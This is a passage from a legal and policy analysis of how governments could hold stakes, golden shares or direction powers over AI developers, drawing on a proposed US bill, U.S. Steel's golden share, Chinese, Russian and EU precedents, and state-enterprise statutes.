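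The company must issue the shares in proportion within each class, so the Treasury would also receive high-vote shares like the founder's. The founder in the earlier example held 20 shares with ten votes each, and investors held 80 with one vote each. The Treasury would receive the same number of each kind and hold 280 of the 560 votes. The founder's portion of the votes would fall from 71% to 36%, ending her control without giving control to the government. If the foundation that appoints OpenAI's directors does so through a special class of shares, the Treasury would get half of that class too. A company might try to avoid this with voting rules that depend on the holder, such as a cap on any single shareholder's votes or extra votes for shares held for several years. The bill doesn't expressly override such rules.

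Under the text, the tax also applies to shares issued later, although Sanders and the Congressional Research Service both called it "one-time". If the Treasury holds 100 of a company's 200 shares after the first transfer and the company then gives employees 20 new shares, the company owes the Treasury another 20. The Treasury has 100 of 220 votes, or 45%, until it receives those shares, and 120 of 240, or half, afterwards.

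Buybacks, by contrast, increase the government's share of the votes. If the Treasury holds 100 of the company's 200 shares and the company buys back ten from private holders, the Treasury has 53% of the votes. Nothing in the bill appears to prevent this, although the American Action Forum describes the government's stake as permanently fixed at 50%. Managers who wanted to avoid state control would have good reason to stop buying back shares.

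### Half the votes, and sometimes more

With exactly half of all the votes, the government's fund could block a merger but not approve one alone. It would often have a majority in ordinary votes, because many count only the shares present at the meeting, and some shareholders always stay away. If the fund holds 100 of 200 shares and private holders of 20 don't vote, it has 100 of 180 votes, or 56%. It could then elect every director, and the bill requires its managers to seek as many seats as the shares entitle them to. Half the votes would probably give the fund control of a listed company with thousands of private owners, but would lead to deadlock at a developer with only a few who all attend.

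Underpaying the tax would give the fund explicit control. The penalty replaces 50% with 60% in the formula, which gives 150 new shares for every 100 existing ones. The fund could then elect directors by itself and, in most companies, remove them. Read literally, the text adds the penalty to the original tax, which may go further than its sponsors intended. A company that had paid nothing would then owe 250 new shares for every 100 existing ones, or 71% of the enlarged total. The penalty applies to "any underpayment", with no stated minimum, so an honest dispute over how many employee options count could reduce private shareholders from half of the votes to a minority. The penalty for failing to file a return would be $1 million, a very small sum for companies of this size.

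### The commissioners and their directors

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, within the Treasury Department, would vote the shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. One member would need experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, and another would represent public safety or national security. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, could hold no interest in any covered company, and could not work for one for five years after leaving the commission.

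The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would also pick representatives for each company's board, who would have to advance the same goals. Under the bill, this would be consistent with their duties even if it hurt the company financially. Nobody could sue them for advancing those goals, or challenge a board decision made in accordance with the clause for that reason.

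This would let the director vote for the six-week pause because it protected the public, without having to argue that it was also profitable. The American Action Forum reads the protection as extending to other directors who agree with her, and objects that shareholders would lose their remedy for what would traditionally be a breach of duty. This drawback is real, since private investors would still own half the company.

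However, the bill doesn't rank its five goals, so a representative who voted to release a model early because a delay would lead to job losses could claim the same immunity as one who voted to hold it back. The bill also doesn't expressly require representatives to follow the commission's instructions. If a representative judged the safeguards adequate and the commission disagreed, the commission might have to wait for the next election to replace her.

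The commission would publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but decisions about particular models are made at board level or below. The disclosure rule for boards calls for an annual report on the positions of "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, but another clause bars commissioners from serving on those boards. The sponsors presumably meant the representatives. Even with that corrected, the report would omit material non-public information, which could easily include the reasons for delaying a release.

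### Could the commission pause two developers at once?

Suppose two rival developers are about to release models that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. If one pauses alone, many of its customers may go to the other. A shareholder with half the votes in each company would be unusually well placed to get both to pause. But S. 4825 forbids the commission from using its voting or governance rights in competing companies to coordinate their competitive conduct, or in any way that has that effect.

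Setting a release date is competitive conduct on any ordinary reading, and the reference to effects means a good motive would be no defence. An arrangement in which one company delays its release on condition that the other does too seems clearly barred.

The commission would be in a stronger legal position if it supported the same safety threshold at each company and applied it separately. Each developer would hold back any model that crossed the threshold, whatever its rival did. If both paused in the same week, it would be because both models were dangerous. A court might accept this, particularly since the bill makes public safety one of the commission's goals, but the wording on effects leaves a real risk that it would not.

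The ban also has a gap. It binds the commission, but a pause would normally come from the boards, because shareholders don't vote on releases. The ban might not cover two representatives who independently reached the same conclusion, though that argument would fail if the commission had told both of them how to vote. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when every representative has the same mandate, and the bill names no enforcer. The think tank also cites section 8 of the Clayton Act, which bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, as a sign of how seriously Congress has taken links between competitors. The bill doesn't exempt the developers themselves from antitrust law, so a direct agreement between them to delay their models would carry its own legal risk.

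### Could the president dismiss the commissioners?

S. 4825 lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the US Supreme Court struck down a clause with the same wording in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, the competition and consumer-protection agency, because their service didn't fit his priorities. The court held by six votes to three that he could do so, because officers who exercise executive power must be removable at will.

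The AI commission would vote shares, as a pension fund does. Unlike the trade commission, it would not issue binding rules, decide cases against companies or sue them in court. A defender could argue that voting shares isn't executive power. The court acknowledged that some offices created by Congress have no executive power, and it did not decide their status.

The argument against the clause seems stronger. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) highlights the court's broad test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The AI commission would sit inside a government department, hold shares that companies were forced to give up, and use them to pursue goals that Congress had set. The court also discussed the Sinking Fund Commission of the 1790s,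 which bought back government debt, and held that the president could have removed its members from that role. So dealing in securities doesn't by itself protect a body's members from removal.

In another case on the same day, the court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. It relied on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the president did not fully control and the government did not wholly own. Supporters of S. 4825 might point out that the government was a minority shareholder in both banks. But the exception rests on monetary policy, and the court may not want to create another one. Talking Points Memo reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in Slaughter, found the Federal Reserve ruling in "serious tension" with that decision.

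If the court struck down the removal clause, the rest of the bill would probably survive, because the court has usually cut out an invalid removal clause and left the agency in place. The president could then dismiss commissioners who supported a pause he disliked or opposed one he wanted. He would still need the Senate's consent for their replacements, and he would have to choose from the congressional leaders' lists unless a court found that the lists restricted his choice too much. S. 4825 sets no quorum, so the remaining commissioners might be able to keep voting the shares.

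The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum and supermajority rules as ways for Congress to limit a president's control over such bodies. If the AI commission needed five votes out of seven, the four members from one party couldn't act alone. This rule would make the commission harder for a president to capture, but also slower to respond when a dangerous model was days from release.

### Objections to the transfer itself

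The Congressional Research Service notes that companies and their shareholders may also challenge the transfer under the Constitution. One likely claim is that it takes private property for public use without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. The government could reply that every tax takes property without compensation, and that courts don't ordinarily treat taxes as takings. A challenger would answer that taxes are normally paid in money, whereas this one would be paid in voting shares and board seats, which looks more like acquiring half the company without paying for it. The government could respond that no shareholder would hand over a share, but this reply is weaker because each would own half as much of the company as before.

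The other claim concerns the kind of tax. The Constitution requires direct taxes, other than those on income, to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on a few companies in a few states. S. 4825 calls its tax an excise on AI activity, and excises are exempt from that rule. Opponents could argue that it is really a tax on property, because the amount depends on who owns the company, not on how much AI work it does. Supporters could answer that it works like an excise, because it applies only to companies that engage in a defined business and have receipts above a threshold.

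If a court ruled that the transfer was a taking, the government would owe compensation, but the bill provides no money for it. Half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion at the $852 billion valuation reported in the summer of 2026.

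## Golden shares and vetoes

A government can get a veto over a company for much less than the cost of half its shares. In June 2025 the US government received one share in the steelmaker U.S. Steel. The share pays no dividend, and the government can't sell it. But U.S. Steel now needs consent from President Trump, or someone he designates, before it closes certain plants, cuts a promised investment or takes several other actions listed in its charter.

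Governments have mostly created golden shares when privatising companies. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, mention Britain's share in BAE Systems and France's in Thales, both defence companies. Brazil's golden share in the aircraft maker Embraer, which the Atlantic Council puts at about 5% of the equity, lets the government veto a takeover. Golden shares give their holders different powers, depending on which acts need consent, who gives it, how long the requirement lasts, whether the holder can transfer the share, and what happens if the company acts without consent.

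### The list in U.S. Steel's charter

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, agreed to buy U.S. Steel in 2023, and President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025 on security grounds. President Trump allowed it that June on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, which gave the government its golden share, one share of Class G preferred stock.

Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the list from the June 2025 charter, and Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025) also reports ten restrictions.

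| Without consent, U.S. Steel may not | End date or exception |
|---|---|
| Amend its charter | Changes that the security agreement provides for |
| Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad | None |
| Reduce, waive or delay its promised investments | Depends on prompt permits |
| Close, idle or sell a plant | Ends 18 June 2027 for Granite City, Illinois, and 18 June 2035 for other plants; exempts temporary idling and force majeure |
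| Ignore the government's recommendations on trade actions | None |
| Make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers | None |
| Sell at average spot prices below 85% of a market index over six months | None |
| Take direct financial help from the Japanese government | Commercial loans and research in Japan |
| Cut employees' base salaries | Ends 18 June 2030 |
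| Materially change where it gets raw materials and steel | Changes meant to benefit the company, its operations or its customers |

Most of these items are plain vetoes. Under the one on trade actions, however, U.S. Steel needs consent to ignore a recommendation from the Treasury and Commerce departments, so a recommendation works almost like an order. The item on investment similarly holds the company to about $11 billion of spending it has already promised. Drafters at an AI developer could use the same technique by listing a programme of safety tests and requiring consent to cut it.

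The items also vary in how easily an outsider could spot a breach. S&P Global (2025) put the market price of hot-rolled coil at $865 a ton in late June 2025. If the index averaged that much over six months, U.S. Steel would need consent to sell below an average of about $735. The sourcing item is much looser, because managers can defend almost any change as meant to benefit the company.

Some restrictions may not be in the charter. Friedman and colleagues list a veto over moving production or jobs abroad, but the charter does not list it separately. The veto may come from the national security agreement, which the parties have not published in full.

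### Who gives consent, and for how long

The charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while Trump is president. At any other time, it requires consent from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House told the Associated Press that the share belonged to "whoever the president is" (*US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have*, 2025), but the charter's wording doesn't support that.

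Techdirt describes the clause as one politician's personal capture of a company. Stephen Heifetz, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign takeovers, told S&P Global that the difference might not matter much, because the agencies report to the president anyway. He is probably right that the president would prevail in a dispute, but a department has specialists and procedures that the president would have to overrule. A president with a personal veto would not have to consult anyone who had read the test results before deciding, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen.

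Trump delegated the job to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, in his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025). He also used the share's other main right, to appoint one director, and chose David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. Press summaries call this seat an independent directorship, which presumably means independent of Nippon Steel. The letter refers to the sixth version of the charter, whereas The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* identifies the June text as the fifth, so the list may have changed since June.

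S&P Global reports that the charter also bars anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace U.S. Steel's management, from acting as the designee. An AI developer would want a similar bar on anyone invested in a rival, who could otherwise delay its releases and read its test results.

The government also receives information from inside the company. Three independent directors form a Government Security Committee, which supervises compliance and reports to both the board and the government. Joseloff (2025), in *Following de novo CFIUS review, U.S. government approves Nippon Steel's proposed acquisition*, relays press reports that the government appoints one of the three and must approve the other two. U.S. Steel has thus agreed in advance to a reporting line that an ordinary government-appointed director would lack. A government with a safety veto over AI releases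 would need a similar reporting line, because it could not judge a release without the test results.

Nippon Steel wanted the government's rights to expire, perhaps after three or four years. According to The Spokesman-Review, officials insisted that the share be permanent. The share is permanent, but some of its vetoes are temporary. From June 2035 the company can close any of its plants without the government's consent, but it will still need consent to change its name. The veto over charter amendments also has no end date, so the company can't remove the government's vetoes from its charter without consent.

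### Acting without consent

Under U.S. Steel's charter, an act without the required consent is void from the start. If the company sold a plant without consent, a court could treat the sale as invalid and leave the plant with U.S. Steel. The company also can't use a merger to avoid the consent requirement, because the clause covers acts done "directly or indirectly".

The government's second remedy comes from Trump's June 2025 order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, which prohibits the takeover unless the companies sign the security agreement and continue to comply with it. A serious breach could therefore put Nippon Steel's ownership of U.S. Steel in doubt, a much greater threat than a fine.

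Voiding an act works well for industrial plants but badly for published model weights, because no court ruling would get the copies back. A veto on publication therefore has to take effect before the weights are released.

### What happened at Granite City

The best-known reported use of the share was to stop U.S. Steel from ending operations at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, though the company's chief executive, David Burritt, says the share was not used. In early September 2025 the company told about 800 workers at the plant that operations would end in November, though it would keep paying them. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal account, based on unnamed sources, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then phoned Burritt and told him that the administration would not allow the shutdown and that Trump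 would use the golden share. On 19 September U.S. Steel reversed the decision. It would keep supplying the plant with steel slabs "indefinitely", according to *Trump Uses 'Golden Share' to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (AIST, 2025).

In 2026 Burritt denied that Trump had vetoed the closure. In CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, he says that the company restarted a blast furnace at the plant because demand had risen, but accepts that closing a plant would require approval. He had earlier told Semafor, in *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026), that the share had not changed the company's strategy. A year after the takeover, a reporter asked Lutnick whether the government had used the share. CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"* reports that he replied "a little bit" but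 indicated that it had not been necessary.

These accounts are consistent if Lutnick threatened a veto and the company backed down before he had to issue one. Burritt could then truthfully say there was no veto. He also has reason to play the episode down because he needs the administration's goodwill, and Trump's officials have reason to take credit for saving 800 jobs.

A veto delivered by telephone is quick, which would help if a dangerous model were days from release. But it may leave no written reasons and no decision that a court could review. Outsiders still disagree about whether the government exercised its veto right at Granite City, and a change to a model's release date is much harder to notice than a plant closure.

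### Could the same route reach an AI developer?

The government got the share because it could stop a deal that both companies badly wanted. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the legal basis was Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) negotiate or impose conditions on a foreign acquisition that threatens national security. Courts can review the conditions but not the president's finding that a threat exists. The article predicts that most challenges to the conditions will fail, since the executive defines the threat they must address.

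That route requires a foreign investor. If an Abu Dhabi fund wanted a large stake in an American developer, CFIUS might ask for a veto over transfers of model weights as a condition of approval. It could not do this with a developer that had only American shareholders. The government would then need either the company's agreement, perhaps in return for money or contracts, or an act of Congress along the lines of S. 4825.

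The article argues that a golden share is more flexible than a fixed ban, because the company can try to talk the government out of a veto in each case. It also likens the company to an agent that owes loyalty to the government as a stockholder. This comparison goes too far, because a right to refuse consent doesn't turn directors into the government's agents, and U.S. Steel's directors still answer to Nippon Steel.

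Joseloff notes that CFIUS has long asked companies for vetoes over particular decisions and for a say in who sits on the board. The government's golden share in U.S. Steel goes further because it covers a broad range of business decisions and lets the government appoint a director itself. At an AI developer, a veto limited to model weights would be much like CFIUS's older practice, but extending it to prices and salaries would make it resemble the U.S. Steel share.

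### China's 1% stakes

Chinese state investors have obtained similar rights by buying very small stakes, usually in the subsidiary that holds a company's domestic licences. These stakes are commonly called *special management shares*. The Communist Party endorsed trials of them at state media companies in 2013, and the practice later spread to private internet companies.

In 2021 a state-owned investor took 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. One of the investor's backers was a fund linked to China's internet regulator. The stake came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats, which went to an official with a background at that regulator. According to Techdirt, TikTok says the arrangement applies only to the Douyin subsidiary and not to the parent company or to TikTok abroad.

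In 2020, a state investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of Weibo, a Chinese social media company listed in the United States, for roughly 10.7 million yuan (about $1.5 million). Weibo has told its American investors that the holder appoints one of the subsidiary's three directors and can veto certain matters related to content and future fundraising. One director in three can't win a vote alone, so the investor's power over those matters must come from the veto.

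Weibo's disclosure shows that a 1% holder can have a written veto over content, but not how often the holder has used it or on what. Regulators can also order a platform to remove material, so an outsider can't tell whether a post disappeared because of the veto or a regulator's order. The director probably matters most as a source of early information about new products, while the company can still change them.

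ByteDance also develops the Doubao AI models, but no public document shows that the 1% stake carries a veto over their release. Even if a content veto covered a chatbot, it might do little to prevent serious harm, because an official who checks a model's answers about politics has no particular reason to test whether it can find flaws in banking software.

### Yandex and the veto that stayed behind

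Yandex, Russia's largest search company and the developer of the YandexGPT models, had a golden share for years while its parent company was Dutch. In 2009 it sold the share to the state-controlled bank Sberbank for one euro. The share let Sberbank block the sale of a large stake in Yandex.

Ten years later, Russian lawmakers proposed limiting foreign ownership of important internet companies. In response, Yandex transferred the special rights to a new body, the Public Interest Foundation, whose board members came from universities, business groups and Yandex's management. The foundation could nominate two directors of the Dutch parent and stop any single investor from acquiring a stake of 10% or more. Its nominees could also block transfers of important intellectual property and of Russian users' personal data. The veto over intellectual property would plausibly cover model weights today,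 which makes it one of the closest precedents for a veto over weights at an AI developer.

In 2024 the Dutch parent sold the Russian business to a group of managers and Russian investors, and it later renamed itself Nebius. Its charter no longer applies to the Russian company. Any special veto there must now come from the new Russian parent's charter, and it is less clear how much of the 2019 list that charter includes.

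A golden share binds only the company that issued it, and the business can move to another company. Moving computers and staff takes months, but a copy of a model's weights can reach a sister company in hours. If the veto stays with the old company, the government has a veto over a company that no longer runs the business. Drafters therefore need to require the company to get the government's consent before it moves the weights anywhere else, including to a company in the same group.

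### Why the Elf veto fell and the Belgian one stood

European Union law limits golden shares because they can deter investors from other countries, and the EU treaties protect the free movement of capital. On 4 June 2002 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against France and in favor of Belgium in two cases about vetoes in the energy industry.

The French case, *Commission v France* (C-483/99), concerned the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Investors needed the economy minister's approval before their holdings could exceed a tenth, a fifth or a third of its capital or votes. The minister could also block the company from selling its shares in four subsidiaries or using them as security for a loan. France said the powers were meant to protect its oil supply in a crisis. The court accepted that aim but rejected the rules because investors couldn't tell from them when the minister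 would refuse, and because his discretion was so wide that he could refuse for reasons unrelated to oil supplies.

In *Commission v Belgium* (C-503/99), the Belgian government held golden shares in a pipeline company and in Distrigaz, a gas company. The minister could oppose the transfer of pipelines and other strategic assets, and certain management decisions about them, if they threatened the country's energy policy. The companies didn't need approval in advance. To oppose a decision, the minister had to act within a strict deadline, give formal reasons and accept review by a court. The European Court of Justice found that these powers went no further than necessary to protect the gas supply.

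Both governments had a good purpose, so purpose can't explain the different results. Belgium's veto covered only particular assets, and its use was subject to a test, a deadline and court review. A state also can't avoid these limits by putting its veto in a company's articles instead of a statute. Britain argued in 2003 that its special share in the airport operator BAA was a matter of ordinary company law, and lost.

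If France took a golden share in Mistral, a veto over "any decision affecting national security" would face the same legal objection as the Elf veto. The veto would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge if it gave the state 20 working days to oppose the transfer of a model's weights, and only when the model had crossed a published threshold for hacking ability. It could still fail if the threshold were low enough to cover harmless models.

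U.S. Steel's golden share, which isn't subject to EU law, falls somewhere between the two. Its list of acts is fairly precise, but the published clause sets no grounds for refusal, no deadline and no duty to explain. The Harvard Law Review article presents that flexibility as an advantage, whereas a similar freedom was the European court's main objection to the Elf veto.

### When a veto forbids a pause

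The list of decisions subject to veto at U.S. Steel reflects a fear that the company will stop producing, but when an AI company has a dangerous model, the greater risk may be that the company keeps developing or deploying it.

A government could copy the plant clause into an AI developer's charter, so that the developer could not "close, idle or sell" a major model service before 2035 without consent. The government might have good reasons, since hospitals and the armed forces could come to depend on the service. But if the developer discovered a new technique that made the model help attackers break into water plants, it might want to suspend the service until it had a fix. Under this clause, the government could refuse.

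U.S. Steel's charter has exceptions for temporary idling and for force majeure, meaning events outside the company's control. Joseloff relays Lutnick's description of the first as covering "normal-course temporary idling for safety, upgrades, etc." A similar exception for AI would cover planned maintenance. It might also cover a halt like OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026, though an emergency isn't obviously "normal-course". An open-ended withdrawal would be harder to call temporary, and a flaw in the developer's own model would hardly count as force majeure. The developer often can't tell at first how long a repair will take, so it can't know whether the temporary idling exception applies.

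If a model were linked to computer break-ins, the developer's staff could in practice switch it off before any minister objected. But if the company's charter made a shutdown without government consent void, a court might order the developer to restore the service. Managers who expected such an order might wait for permission while the break-ins continued.

The investment clause could have the same effect less obviously. For example, a developer might have promised to spend $10 billion on computing capacity by 2028 and need the government's consent to delay. If it decided to postpone the last data centre until its safeguards had caught up, the government could refuse, even if nobody drafting the clause had thought about safety.

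A government can't use a veto to order new safety work, but it can make such work a condition of its consent. A developer that wants to sell a model will probably agree to a month of testing with outside experts. A developer content to use its model only internally has no reason to agree, so the government would need a contract, a regulation or a power to give orders.

### A safety veto in plain words

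A golden share for an AI developer could avoid these problems with clauses like the following. In them, the "safety office" is whichever public body holds the share, and the "schedule" is a published annex to the charter.

1. The company needs the safety office's written consent before it releases a listed model to outsiders, publishes or transfers the weights, or removes a listed safeguard for any customer, including a government. A listed model is one that has crossed a danger threshold in the schedule.
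2. The company must send the office its test results 20 working days in advance. The office may refuse only if the act would materially raise the risk of serious harm. It must give written reasons, and a court can review them.
3. If the office misses the deadline, the company may release the model or remove the safeguard. It may not publish or transfer the weights until it has an answer.
4. The company never needs consent to delay, restrict, pause or withdraw a model, or to add a safeguard. The office may not ask the company to give up this freedom in return for consent to something else.
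5. The company may end its own pause without consent, unless the pause followed a serious incident of a kind described in the schedule.
6. The company may not cut, skip or postpone the safety tests in the schedule without consent.
7. The company may not move the weights to another company, even one in the same group, unless that company has accepted these rules. An independent custodian holds a second key, without which nobody can export the weights.
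8. The office may not transfer the share. The rights belong to the office and not to a named person, and nobody with a financial interest in a rival may exercise them.

Clause 4 prevents the U.S. Steel problem. Its second sentence stops a minister from approving the developer's new model on condition that it keep an old one running. However, the clause could let a developer use "safety" as an excuse to drop an unprofitable service that hospitals needed. The government could address this with a supply contract that requires notice and a backup but still allows an emergency stop.

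Deciding what the office's silence should mean is harder. If silence always meant consent, an understaffed office would approve dangerous models by falling behind, but if it always meant refusal, the office could block a release forever without giving a reason that anyone could challenge. Clause 3 therefore treats silence as consent when the company can undo the act, such as releasing a hosted model that it can later withdraw, and as refusal when it can't, such as publishing weights. In the EU, this would leave the release veto close to the Belgian model. The weights veto would be more exposed to legal challenge, and would have to rely on its narrow scope and on a court that could order the office to decide.

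Clause 5 leaves precautionary pauses to the company. Requiring consent for every restart might be worse, because managers would hesitate to stop a training run if they needed an official's signature to resume it. Clause 5 still gives managers a reason to describe a serious incident as a minor one, so the schedule should define incidents by facts that outsiders can check, such as whether a model reached a system it had no permission to use.

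Voiding an act is a weak remedy once the weights have gone, so clause 7 adds a second key. The key works only if the developer keeps no other usable copy, and the custodian becomes a target for spies and thieves. A key that only approves exports is less risky than one that also gives access to the weights.

The veto in the draft does not cover training or internal use, because researchers start and stop runs every day and a 20-day wait for each would halt the company's work. As a result, a dangerous model could operate inside the developer for months before the veto applied. Drafters could narrow that gap by requiring consent before staff connect a listed model to the open internet.

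A government that also held enough ordinary shares could get around clause 4 by replacing directors who supported a pause or by voting to delete the clause. U.S. Steel's charter protects the government's rights by requiring its consent to amendments. A safety veto also needs protection from the government, such as a rule that changing clause 4 requires approval from a majority of the other shareholders.

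## Statutory powers to give directions, and their limits

Where the state owns a whole enterprise, parliaments have often gone further than vetoes and let ministers give orders. A typical statute puts a board in charge of the enterprise, lets a minister set its objectives, and requires the board to follow the minister's directions in stated circumstances. Legislators wrote these laws for businesses such as coal and electricity, but a government that founded a state-owned AI developer could easily copy one.

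### The board's job and the minister's

Britain's *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946* created the National Coal Board to mine the country's coal, develop the industry efficiently, and sell coal at prices it thought best for the public interest. The minister of fuel and power appointed its nine members. After consulting the board, he could give it directions "of a general character" on matters that he thought affected the national interest, and it had to follow them.

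The board also needed the minister's approval for the broad outlines of its large investment programmes and its research. At an AI developer, a clause like that could matter more than the power of direction, because most of the work before a release is research. The minister could refuse to approve a research programme on automated hacking, or one on safety, without giving a direction.

New Zealand separates the roles of ministers and boards more firmly. Under the *State-Owned Enterprises Act 1986*, the board makes all operating decisions, in line with a yearly *statement of corporate intent* that covers the company's objectives, activities and performance targets. Ministers can only direct the board to include or omit particular provisions in that statement, and set the dividend.

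The Canadian cabinet has stricter control over objectives. Under the *Financial Administration Act* (1985), most federal state-owned corporations must submit a corporate plan to the cabinet for approval every year. The cabinet can attach conditions, and a corporation must get an amendment approved before it departs from the plan. If a developer's plan ruled out publishing model weights, its managers would need the cabinet's consent to publish any, much as if publication were a reserved matter in the company's charter.

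Britain combined these methods when it set up Great British Energy, a state-owned power company, in 2025. The energy secretary states priorities that the company's plans must reflect, and can also give it directions. The explanatory notes to the *Great British Energy Act 2025* describe directions as a reserve power, for cases that need something faster and more precise than company law. Priorities are the ordinary route, and the first set, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement of Strategic Priorities to Great British Energy* (2025), took the form of an open letter to the chief executive.

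### Five statutes compared

Canada's power of direction is in an earlier part of the *Financial Administration Act*. Australia's is in the *Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013*, which covers companies and other bodies that the federal government owns.

| Statute | Who directs | On what | Duty to consult | Publication | Compensation | Directors' protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
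| UK, coal, 1946 | Minister of fuel and power | General matters affecting the national interest | The board | In the board's annual report, unless the minister thinks this would harm the national interest | None in the direction clause | None in the direction clause |
| New Zealand, 1986 | Finance minister and responsible minister together | Contents of the statement of corporate intent; the dividend | The board | Before parliament within 12 sitting days | A separate clause makes the government pay for services it wants | Only for supplying information to ministers |
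| Canada, 1985 | The cabinet, on a minister's recommendation | Anything it considers in the public interest | The board | Before both houses within 15 sitting days | None in the direction clauses | Not accountable for the consequences if they act honestly and carefully |
| Australia, 2013 | Finance minister | Applying a government policy to the enterprise | The enterprise | As a legislative instrument, which parliament can't disallow | None in the direction clauses | None in the direction clauses |
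| UK, Great British Energy, 2025 | Energy secretary | No list of subjects | The company and others as appropriate | Published and put before Parliament, with no deadline | None in the direction clause | None in the direction clause |

These powers apply only to state-owned enterprises, although Britain took separate powers in 2025 to instruct private steelmakers. A partial sale can end them. New Zealand's government holds most of the votes in several listed companies and decides who sits on their boards, but the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *General principles* states that ministers have no formal power to give those companies directions. If New Zealand sold 49% of a state-owned developer on the same terms, it could still replace the board but could no longer give it directions.

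A minister's power to direct a public body can depend on the legal form the government chose for it. New Zealand's Crown Entities Act sorts public bodies into grades (New Zealand Legislation, 2026). Ministers can direct a Crown agent to "give effect to" government policy, but an autonomous Crown entity need only "have regard to" it. They can't direct an independent Crown entity on policy unless another law allows it. A public institute that trained models could therefore be free to reject a minister's view on a release, or be required to follow it, depending on the grade it received when parliament created it.

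Canada exempts some corporations from the directive rules, including the central bank and, for most purposes, the public broadcaster. It also exempts corporations that its intelligence services set up, with a minister's written authorisation, to carry out the services' work. If the country's signals intelligence agency created such a corporation to develop AI, the cabinet couldn't use the ordinary directive power over it, and the duty to publish directives wouldn't apply either. The agency would presumably control the developer through its own rules, which might be secret.

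### General orders and specific ones

The coal minister could give the board only general directions, so the minister could tell it to keep larger stocks but probably not to close a particular pit. This limit was meant to confine ministers to policy and leave the board answerable for each decision. At an AI developer, an order to release no model with dangerous hacking abilities until outside experts have tested it would be a general direction, but an order to release the new model on Friday would not.

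A minister who may give only general directions can get around that limit by writing a general rule that fits only one case. If the developer has just one finished model, an order to release "every model that completed testing before 1 March" is general in form only. The board could ask a court to consider the order's effect as well as its wording, but it would have to sue the minister who appoints its members.

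The 1946 act also had an exception for complaints. If a consumers' council reported a problem and the minister found a defect in the board's general arrangements for supplying coal, he could give whatever directions he thought necessary to fix it. Under an AI statute with the same exception, customers waiting for a withheld model could complain about poor supply, and the minister might then treat the board's caution as the defect.

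More recent British laws have dropped the restriction. *Part 14 Civil nuclear sector* (2023) of the Energy Act allows "general or particular" directions to Great British Nuclear, a state-owned company that promotes new nuclear power stations. UK Parliament's *Great British Energy Bill*, as the House of Lords amended it in February 2025, used similar words. There is a good argument for allowing particular directions in an emergency. If a model is helping attackers break into hospitals, a minister needs to be able to order the company to switch it off immediately, and a general statement of policy would be too slow. However, the same power would also allow the minister to order the company to switch the model back on.

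### Writing, consultation and publication

All five statutes require the minister to consult the board before giving a direction, so the board has a chance to present its test results before he commits himself in public. None sets a minimum consultation period or obliges the minister to accept the board's advice. British courts generally expect consultation to be genuine and to allow enough time for a considered reply, so a call to the chairman an hour before signing might not count, although a real emergency might leave no more time than that.

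New Zealand's ministers must give their notices in writing. A written order shows who gave it and what it covered. Both points were still in dispute a year after the telephone call about U.S. Steel's Granite City plant. A written order also protects the board if a minister later denies having asked for a release that went wrong.

Putting a direction before parliament lets opponents question the minister about it, but in most cases only after the direction has been given. New Zealand's parliament usually sits three days a week, so a deadline of 12 sitting days allows at least four weeks. In Canada, a directive that the cabinet issued just after parliament rose for the summer might not reach either house until October. If the directive required a developer to publish a model's weights, thousands of people could have downloaded them by then. A statute for AI would need a shorter deadline for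 irreversible orders, and would preferably require the government to publish them before they take effect.

In June 1947 a member of parliament asked Emanuel Shinwell, the coal minister, what directions he had given the Coal Board. Hansard (1947), the official record of Parliament's debates, shows that he declined to say. The act provided for directions to appear in the board's annual report, and he thought Parliament shouldn't review them more often than that. He could also leave a direction out of the report if he thought publishing it would harm the national interest. A minister could easily use a similar exception to keep an order about a model's hacking abilities secret. It would be better to publish the order and withhold only the technical details that could help an attacker.

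Parliament usually can't cancel the order either. In Australia, a government policy order is a legislative instrument, according to AustLII's text of the rule for companies. Either house can normally strike down this type of regulation, but the act removes that power for these orders. Short of passing a new law, members can only embarrass the finance minister over an order to release a dangerous model.

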